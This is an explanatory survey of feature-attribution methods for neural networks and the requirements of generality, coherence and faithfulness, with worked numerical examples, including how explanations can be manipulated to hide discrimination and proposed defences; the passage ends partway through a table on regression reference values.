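# Requirements for interpretability metrics: independence from architecture and task, comparable scores, and faithfulness

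## Attribution methods and what is asked of them

An attribution method gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a numerical attribution score for its contribution to a neural network's output. People use these methods because a trained network provides only outputs and millions of learned parameters, without reasons for the outputs. With attribution scores, a doctor can see which region of a scan raised a network's prediction of disease, and an engineer can discover that an animal classifier depends on the background of the photographs.

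Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. There is no ground truth for what a network used, so researchers have proposed requirements for a good method. Generality requires that a method be defined for any network structure and any target task. Coherence requires that scores mean the same thing across neurons, layers and models, which makes them comparable. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on an input.

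### A network as a function

Attribution methods treat a network as a function f that turns a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) into a score. An image is represented by its pixel brightnesses, and a sentence by a vector of numbers for each word, called the word's embedding. The function is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by learned weights, adds them up and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit that computes one such number is called a neuron, and the numbers inside the network are called activations or hidden states.

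A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect. A convolutional network, long the standard for images, slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid produces a feature map, a coarse picture of where the pattern that grid detects occurs. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, mixes the vectors of different words using weights that it computes anew for each input.

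A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution method explains a single number, so its user picks a class and then either its logit or its probability. The choice matters because a probability close to 1 barely changes even when the logit changes a lot.

Most methods also need something to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that blaming an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what would have happened without the cause. They represented this absence with a baseline input x′, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the attribution scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

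### How the main families compute scores

The oldest attribution methods, which also need the least computation, use gradients. The score of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes the scores of all features. A common variant multiplies the gradient by xᵢ. A one-feature network that Sundararajan and colleagues used, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows the weakness of both methods. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give the feature a score of 0, although the output has risen from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1.

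Integrated gradients, the remedy from the same paper, adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. Completeness holds in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

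The choice of baseline can determine the attribution. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct for the same model and prediction, but they compare the input with different baselines.

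Removal methods don't need gradients. Occlusion hides one feature, or one patch of an image, and uses the drop in the output as its score. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a version called EXPLAIN, which substitutes each possible value of the feature and averages the resulting predictions. The paper illustrates it with a perfect model of a parity rule over three binary features, plus a fourth, irrelevant feature. Hiding any one of the three lowers the probability of the correct class from 1 to 0.5, so each scores 0.5, and the fourth scores 0. Hiding one feature at a time gives misleading scores when features are redundant. For example, if the output is 1 whenever at least one of two features is 1, and both features are 1, hiding either leaves the output unchanged. Both then score 0, although together they account for the whole output.

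Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, repair this by considering every subset of features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present, and let d be the number of features. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S without feature i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins those already present, over all orders in which the features could arrive. With the two redundant features, whichever arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. The exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which generally rules it out beyond about 20 features, and practical tools sample instead.

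LIME, another removal method, creates many copies of the input with some features hidden, records the network's output on each, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the attribution scores. KernelSHAP runs the same sort of regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression covers every subset of features.

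Class activation maps were built for convolutional networks. The best known is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017). It weights each feature map Aₖ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, by wₖ, the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. The heat map is ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ), enlarged to the size of the image. It is coarse because its resolution is that of the feature maps.

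Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule, neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with relevance 10 has inputs 1 and 2 with weights 3 and 1, the contributions are 3 and 2, so the inputs receive 6 and 4. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the scores at the input add up to the model's output f(x). The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is the denominator, so practitioners add a small constant to it or give positive contributions more weight. DeepLIFT is a similar method that distributes the difference between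 the model's output and its output on a baseline input.

Sarpong and Commey trace the disagreements among all these methods to a few choices: what the absence of a feature means, which reference to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to conserve. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Scores produced by different choices can therefore hardly be comparable.

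### Two things called a metric

The phrase "interpretability metric" covers two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. One kind describes the model. For example, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of the input's information each layer discards, and proposes this as a new metric for examining a network in addition to its test accuracy. Attribution scores also describe the model.

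The other sort of metric rates an explanation, which is the usual meaning in current reviews. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed such a metric or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly concern fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and three more partly do. One of the largest groups, with 75 references, consists of tests that perturb features in the order an explanation ranks them and record how the output changes. According to the review, few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good value. A reader can therefore interpret an explanation's score of 0.4 only by comparing it with another score.

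Coherence means different things for attribution scores and faithfulness scores. Attribution scores are coherent if 0.3 in an early layer stands for as much as 0.3 in a late layer or in another network. Faithfulness scores are coherent if explanations that score 0.3 on different networks are equally good. A method could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Generality and coherence

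Both words come from two 2019 papers that share an author. In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how much information about each input word a language model's hidden states retain. They argued that existing measures relied on heuristic assumptions and so fell short in two ways.

The first shortfall was in coherency, which they defined as "consistent explanations across different neurons, layers, and models". Their example was a set of gradient heat maps, one per layer, in which the third layer was by far the darkest, but only because its parameters had larger absolute values. The same effect appears in a ReLU network when one hidden layer's weights and offsets are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights are divided by 10. Every output stays the same, but the gradient of the first of these layers with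 respect to the input becomes ten times larger.

The other complaint was that most measures worked only for certain architectures or tasks. Gradient-based measures require differentiable or smooth activations. Inversion methods, which rebuild an image from feature maps, rely on operations, such as enlarging a map, that have no natural counterpart in text.

Ma and colleagues repeated both requirements for image networks and specified that a coherent metric should allow comparisons between networks trained for different tasks, between different architectures trained for the same task, and between layers of one network. They reasoned that a general measure, one tied to no architecture or task, should "theoretically" allow these comparisons. But generality alone does not make scores comparable, since one can compute gradients on any two differentiable networks and still get numbers on different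 scales.

Guan and colleagues summed up the field in a table that gave LRP a cross on all four criteria (neurons, layers, models and generality), gradient and inversion methods three crosses each, and their own measure none. The table reflects their reasoning rather than experimental results, and its scope is narrow. They acknowledged that black-box methods such as LIME and SHAP can explain any model, but faulted them for ignoring the intermediate layers. Their own measure, like those of Ma and colleagues, relies on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty in information theory.

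Generality covers two properties, and a method can have one without the other. The first is that the method can run on any network. The second is that its result does not depend on how the network was built. Sundararajan and colleagues had already defined the second property precisely in 2017. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input, however different their construction, and a method has implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks identical attributions. They reasoned that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and this definition does not refer to the implementation. They were also concerned that training from different starting points can produce different parameter values that compute the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to differ as a result.

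The distinction is needed because gradients, which depend only on the function, are implementation invariant but of no use on a decision tree, whose output changes in steps. Occlusion is implementation invariant and also works on any architecture, because it uses only the model's outputs. LRP needs a propagation rule for each kind of layer, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it can also give functionally equivalent networks different scores.

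### Faithfulness

A method could run on every network, return comparable numbers, and still misdescribe what the networks do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation leaves the judge worse off than one that looks wrong.

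User studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. In a second example, Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights look more sensible when the model deserves trust, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore excluded human judgement and human-provided labels from any test of faithfulness.

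What remains are tests that rest on assumptions, and they identified three:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this view a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, which is close to requiring implementation invariance.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so that explanations should not jump when the input barely changes.
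- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

Tests that remove features depend on the last assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg chose not to endorse. These tests give an explanation a faithfulness score based on how the output changes. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes features from the most important down, and a large fall in the output counts in the explanation's favour. For sufficiency, the tester removes the least important features first, and the output should hardly change while the top-ranked features remain. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the changes in output as features are removed one after another. When independence fails, as with the two redundant features described earlier, removing whichever one an explanation ranks first changes nothing, so an accurate explanation looks worthless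 at the first step.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to calling a method faithful or unfaithful based on a counterexample. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a counterexample can always be found. They asked researchers to assess the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. The count by Dembinsky and colleagues suggests that the field has since produced many graded scores but has not agreed on what score is high enough.

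### Earlier versions, and words with several meanings

Much of this predates modern deep learning. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed ways of extracting readable rules from neural networks. Duch's *Understanding the data* lists the survey's criteria, including the rules' fidelity to the network, their consistency, and the method's "translucency", meaning whether it analyses individual nodes or the network's function as a whole.

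In 2018, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec applied these ideas to explanations of single predictions. *Properties of Explanations*, a textbook chapter that sets out their list, defines translucency as how far a method relies on looking inside the model, and portability as the range of models on which it works. There is a trade-off between the two, since a method that only changes inputs and observes outputs is highly portable but has no translucency, which leaves it with less information to use. Portability is generality in the sense of being able to run on any model. Robnik-Šikonja recommended general methods partly because they let users compare different types of model.

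Consistency, another item on the list, is how similar the explanations are for models that are trained on the same task and make similar predictions. It resembles implementation invariance but is stricter, because it also covers models whose outputs are similar without being equal on every input. The chapter calls consistency "somewhat tricky" because two models can reach similar predictions from different features (the Rashomon effect), in which case their explanations should differ.

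These words mean different things in different papers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, the review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), uses "coherence" for agreement with background knowledge and beliefs, which is plausibility and is unrelated to comparing scores. It places implementation invariance under "consistency". Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" for stability when someone repeats the same evaluation. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) places "coherency" under continuity, which concerns similar explanations and how well one can distinguish different ones.

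Guan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues sought comparability between models. Dembinsky and colleagues, who sort their metrics by seven qualities, do not list it as a separate quality. The closest match in a recent classification is the group of "axiomatic" metrics in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), which includes checks that important properties carry over from one architecture or task to another.

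## Independence from network structure

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) warn in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that if a method lacks implementation invariance, its scores may carry information about the architecture. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), methods that only evaluate the function, such as occlusion and Shapley values, have this property, as do methods that rely purely on its gradient. Methods with their own rules for passing scores backwards through the layers are not guaranteed to have it.

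### Why gradients satisfy the requirement

If two networks give equal outputs everywhere, their gradients are also equal. This is because the partial derivative of f with respect to feature i is the limit of [f(x with xᵢ increased by t) − f(x)] / t as t shrinks to 0, which contains only outputs. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline averages these derivatives over the same points for both networks, so its scores are also equal.

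In practice, a computer goes backwards through the hidden layers instead of taking this limit. The chain rule guarantees the same result. If a network turns an input u into a hidden value h and then into an output y,

∂y/∂u = ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂u

The left side of the chain rule, ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g, does not contain the intermediate function h. Sundararajan and colleagues treat h as an implementation detail and remark that the chain rule is "essentially about implementation invariance".

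The comparison assumes that both networks are explained with the same settings. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for a variant of integrated gradients that also takes a causal graph of the features as input. Their proof changes only the model, and they regard keeping the graph fixed as part of what the axiom means. For ordinary integrated gradients, the baseline is the setting to keep fixed.

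The derivatives must also exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients has no value for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the function is not differentiable anywhere on the path between them. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the maximum is written. Common software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ yields the scores (0, 1), while the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ yields (1, 0). Exact ties like this are rare in real data.

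Invariant methods can still disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value along the path, while Shapley values give each feature half. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

### Two equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT and LRP replace the slope at a point with the average slope over a longer step, often called a discrete gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary backpropagation can compute both with one change at each nonlinear unit. Backpropagation multiplies by the unit's derivative. DeepLIFT multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured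 from the baseline. The common version of LRP, ε-LRP, multiplies by the unit's output divided by its input.

Long steps cross the flat regions where gradients vanish, but the chain rule no longer protects them from dependence on network structure. Sundararajan and colleagues write that a ratio of differences does not equal the product of two such ratios. This is wrong for a single chain of numbers, since the middle term cancels and (Δy/Δh) × (Δh/Δu) is always Δy/Δu. The problem arises when a unit adds up several inputs, because its average slope then depends on all of them together, and therefore on what the network adds up before applying the ReLU.

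Their counterexample has this form. The two networks are

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the networks agree. When x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in f and zero or a negative number in g, so both outputs are 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

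Integrated gradients follows the path (3α, α), along which both networks compute ReLU(2α − 1). The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the path and (1, −1) on the second, so the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5.

DeepLIFT's scores depend on the position of the constant −1. In f, the inner ReLUs pass on changes of 3 and 1 in full. The input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, an average slope of 1/2, which halves the contributions of both features, to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the subtraction happens inside the first ReLU, whose input rises by 3 and whose output rises by 2. The outer ReLU has an average slope of 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. The threshold therefore reduces the magnitude of both scores in f, but only that of x₁'s score in g.

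| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g | Sum on f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion, replacing a feature with 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 and 1 |
| LRP, constants left out of the rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 and 1 |
| ε-LRP, constants counted | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 and 2 |

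The two LRP rows differ because of biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Sundararajan and colleagues report (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) for LRP, which the rule gives when it divides relevance among the inputs alone. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator and prove that ε-LRP then equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Gradient × input is implementation invariant, so this version of LRP is too, although LRP is well known for lacking that property.

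Counting the biases makes LRP's scores invariant but incomplete. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, because the bias absorbs the remaining −1. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that relevance stays constant from layer to layer only if the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out. In this example, LRP's scores can be either complete or invariant, while those of integrated gradients are both.

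### Structure in larger networks

The difference between f and g is modest, since both sets of scores have the right signs. The z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance only to neurons with positive contributions, can produce much larger errors. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this on an image network in which some regions of the image have no connection to the class being explained. An added layer contains two extra neurons that collect the activations from the disconnected regions, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, and their contributions cancel in the next layer. The network's function stays the same, but the z⁺ rule now gives most of the relevance to regions that cannot affect the output.

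For example, suppose a network outputs x₁, with inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1. Adding two neurons that each compute 10x₂ and enter the output with weights +1 and −1 leaves the output at 1 + 10 − 10 = 1. The z⁺ rule counts only the positive contributions, 1 from x₁ and 10 from the first added neuron, so it gives x₁ 1/11 of the relevance and x₂ 10/11. The basic LRP rule keeps both signs, so x₂ receives relevance of 10 and −10, which correctly sums to 0.

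Nobody builds networks with such cancelling pairs, but harmless redundancy is common. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature map. After training, an engineer can merge such a layer into the neighbouring convolution without changing the network's output. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) lists how to divide a network into components as an open question for LRP, DeepLIFT and similar methods. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022), a study of how detectors recognise generated images, merges these layers before applying LRP.

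*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) makes this habit a general remedy by rewriting the network in a standard equivalent form before explaining it. Canonization removes only the differences that the rewriting procedure covers. For example, merging adjacent linear layers would not turn f into g, because the constant comes before the ReLU in one and after it in the other.

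Methods for scoring pairs of features can also give different scores for equivalent networks. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) observe that Neural Interaction Detection inspects the weights of the first layer, which can differ greatly between equivalent networks. Contextual decomposition has the same problem because of how it splits the biases.

### Which scores can be compared between layers

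Implementation invariance concerns scores for the input. Scores for hidden neurons are more fragile, since equivalent networks need not even have the same neurons. The rescaling of weights described earlier shows the problem, and one hidden unit is enough to work out the numbers:

f(x) = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x), with x = 2, w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5

The hidden unit's activation is 3 and the output is 1.5. Dividing w₁ by 4 and multiplying w₂ by 4 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number.

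| Quantity | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 2 |
| Hidden activation | 3 | 0.75 |
| Output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient at the hidden unit | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation at the hidden unit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient is larger at the input than at the hidden unit in the original network, but smaller in the rescaled one. Rescaling can therefore reverse a claim, based on raw gradients, that one layer is "more sensitive" than another, even though it doesn't change the output. Gradient × activation avoids this because the activation shrinks by the same factor as the gradient grows. It is also in the same unit as the output, so a score of 1.5 in any layer represents 1.5 units of output.

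That makes gradient × activation better suited to comparing layers, though it can still give different totals for networks that compute the same function. In the earlier pair of networks, at the input (3, 1), the two inner ReLUs of f have activations of 3 and 1 and gradients of 1 and −1, so the layer's scores add up to 2. In g, the activations are 2 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Integrated gradients applied to the same layer, from its activations at the baseline to those at the input, gives a total of 1 in both networks because of completeness.

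Even with a complete method and the same baseline, only the total of the scores is independent of network structure. Replacing a hidden neuron with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, gives each copy half the score. A ranking of single neurons by score therefore depends partly on how the network spreads its computation across neurons. It is safest to compare the shares of the output change that groups of neurons carry, using a complete method and the same baseline.

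### Shifting the input

The baseline is one of the settings that must stay fixed, but it is not always obvious what keeping it fixed means. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Without retraining, they then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0. If a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b and the shift is m, changing its bias to b − w·m makes it compute the same number from the shifted image. The two networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

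The heat maps from plain gradients stayed the same, as did those from guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which estimate the input pattern that excites a network's neurons. The maps from gradient × input and LRP changed. Those from integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the input, and its maps changed whenever the underlying method's did.

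A one-pixel example explains the pattern. Suppose the first network computes 2x and the pixel is 0.5, so its output is 1. Shifting the input by −1 makes the pixel −0.5, and the second network computes 2x + 2, which is again 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 both give 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, which is 0 in the first network and −1 in the second, gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 in both.

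The number 0 represents black in one encoding and white in the other, so a user who keeps the baseline at 0 switches from comparing the pixel with black to comparing it with white. Kindermans and colleagues called their requirement input invariance and presented it as a second axiom alongside implementation invariance. The two networks are not strictly functionally equivalent, because their outputs match only when one of them receives a shifted image.

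They also built shifts that make the black baseline fail. One added a checkered pattern to every image. For another, they calculated the shift that would make gradient × input display a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The cat then appeared in the maps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. It did not appear in the maps of PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, because a constant shift does not change the covariance.

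These results are less damaging to integrated gradients than the cat example suggests. The "black" baseline in these tests was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value, which no longer corresponds to black when the shift varies across pixels. If the user applies the same shift to the baseline x′, then x − x′ and the gradients along the path stay the same, and so do the scores, for any shift. LRP and gradient × input have no adjustable baseline, because their formulas fix it at zero. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which would undo the shifts they tried, but they do not consider this a systematic solution. They also worry about sound and text, where a user could not spot a misleading attribution by looking at it.

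### Networks that agree only on real data

Functionally equivalent networks must give the same output for every input, including images of pure noise and loan applicants with impossible combinations of age and income. Training does not constrain a network's behaviour on such unrealistic inputs, and users rarely test it. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic input but differ on others, and implementation invariance does not apply to such a pair.

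Consider a credit model with two features that are equal for every real applicant. Feature x₁ is a protected characteristic and x₂ is a harmless-looking column that happens to match it. The model's owner can choose any number c in

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − c)x₁ + c x₂

For real applicants the output is x₁ whatever the value of c, so no test on real data can reveal c. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and LRP all give scores of 1 − c for x₁ and c for x₂. With c = 0 the protected characteristic gets all the credit, with c = 1 it gets none, and with c = 5 the scores are −4 and 5. Each set of scores is correct for its function, because the functions differ at inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur.

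Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves identically on realistic inputs but has manipulated explanations. This is possible because realistic inputs typically occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs, and the gradient in directions that leave this surface can take any value. They confirmed the result in experiments with several explanation methods, architectures and data sets.

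Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked methods that need only the model's outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP hide features, which produces many unrealistic inputs. The attackers trained a detector to recognise these inputs and built it into the model. The model then decided by race on realistic inputs and by an unrelated feature on the others. The explanations were based mostly on the unrealistic inputs, so they attributed the model's decisions to the harmless feature while the model discriminated against real people. Sundararajan and colleagues had correctly described LIME as completely agnostic to the implementation, but this does not prevent the attack. The attack depends on the function's outputs for inputs that the explanation method generates but that don't occur in real use, regardless of how the function is written.

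As a defence, Anders and colleagues proposed removing the part of the explanation that points away from the surface on which the data lie. In the credit example, real applicants lie along the direction (1, 1), and projecting the gradient (1 − c, c) onto it gives (1/2, 1/2) whatever c the owner chooses.

Sarpong and Commey describe an equivalent step for Shapley values in their 2026 survey. The output is averaged over real inputs that share the visible features, instead of filling in hidden features with reference values. Suppose half of the applicants have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the others have x₁ = x₂ = 0. With nothing visible, the average output is 0.5. Once either feature is visible, the other must match it, so the output is 1. Each feature therefore gets 0.25, again for every c. For realistic problems, the method requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when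 there are many.

Michiels and colleagues reach a different answer in their 2026 paper, which aims to find the genes that drive a cell's behaviour and does not discuss manipulation. Their method scores a feature by its direct effect plus its effect through other features it causes. If the user declares that x₁ causes x₂ in the credit example, x₁ gets a direct score of 1 − c and an indirect score of c, which total 1 for any c, and x₂ gets 0. If the user declares the reverse, x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Whoever supplies the causal graph therefore controls the total, and the model's owner no longer does.

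All these defences break the rule that a feature absent from the model should score 0. When c = 0, the formula does not contain x₂, yet the projected gradient and the averaged Shapley values both give it half the credit. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method breaks this rule, as do the Shapley variants that account for dependence. They defend this as the purpose of including dependencies, and note that the practice remains contested. An auditor needs the rule to find out which columns the program reads, but has to abandon it to get protection from behaviour off the data.

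### The case for using the structure

Defenders of LRP and related methods argue that ignoring the network's structure throws away useful information. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that these methods produce good explanations with only one forward and one backward pass, because their rules can use the intermediate layers. This is again the trade-off between portability and translucency. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* adds that methods using only predictions or gradients are typically slower.

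The second argument concerns noise. In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem called gradient shattering, which makes gradient-based heat maps look speckled. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features* reports that some LRP rules resist shattering and produce heat maps with little visible noise. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* describes a rule with a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. At γ = 0, LRP gives the same result as gradient × input and is typically noisy. Raising γ makes the explanation more robust.

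That adjustment brings back the dependence on structure. In the small network with the cancelling neurons, where x₂ has no effect, γ = 0 gives x₂ a score of 0. With γ = 1, the two positive contributions double to 2 and 20 while the negative one stays at −10, for a total of 12. x₂ then receives 10/12 of the relevance, or 0.83. Without the redundant pair, x₂ would get 0 at any γ. A defender of LRP can fairly reply that a trained network is unlikely to contain such a pair, and that a method should do well on the networks people use. The case for LRP is then empirical and has to be made again for each architecture and choice of rules.

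New architectures have repeatedly tested the requirement that metrics be independent of network structure. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid units, smooth alternatives to ReLU that output 0.5 at an input of 0. ε-LRP uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. At an input of 0.01 that ratio is about 50, although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies two signals, as in ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 2, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Such products occur in the gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers, and older propagation methods cannot handle some of them at all.

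Researchers have responded by writing more rules. *AttnLRP* (2024) extends LRP to attention layers and argues that customisable rules lead to more faithful explanations than noisy gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) considers the approach promising for language models because it redistributes the logit, which relates directly to the prediction.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to make LRP independent of the architecture by working on the computation graph, the record of every elementary operation that the network performs. When an operation needs a value that is not yet available, the program creates a placeholder, called a Promise, continues through the graph until it finds the value, and then computes the relevance it had postponed. This brings LRP closer to running on any network, but it does not by itself provide implementation invariance, because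 equivalent networks can have different graphs. Whether equivalent networks ought to receive the same explanation is a separate question.

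## Independence from the target task

Every attribution method described so far explains a function with one output number. An attribution method takes this number from the task, along with three other things that its user may never notice choosing:

- a single number to explain
- a neutral baseline
- a meaning for "feature absent"
- a set of features that can receive scores

Image classification has all four. The number is the logit or the probability of one class. For a two-class model, a logit of 0 is neutral because it marks the boundary between the classes. The features are pixels or patches, and a grey or blurred patch represents a missing one.

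Even here, a feature's absence can be defined in several ways. Besides the two described earlier (a fixed value, and an average over real inputs that share the visible features), Sarpong and Commey list an average over values drawn without regard to the visible features. For a 19-year-old loan applicant whose years of employment are hidden, such a draw could fill in 30 years. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

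### Regression: zero is not neutral

A regression model predicts a single number, such as a price or an age. Comparing it with zero is rarely sensible, since few people want to know why a house costs 300,000 euros instead of 0 euros. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* therefore includes a reference value ỹ in the question and explains the difference f(x) − ỹ. The scores have the same unit as the prediction, for example euros or years.

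The paper's example is an auction in which the item sells for the highest bid. Two people bid 1,100 and 900. If an absent bidder counts as a bid of 0, the Shapley values are 650 and 450. Now suppose the seller would not accept less than 1,000 and wants to know who produced the gain of 100. Only the first bidder did. Applying Shapley values to max(0, f(x) − 1000) gives that answer, but adjusting the old scores does not:

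| Calculation | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
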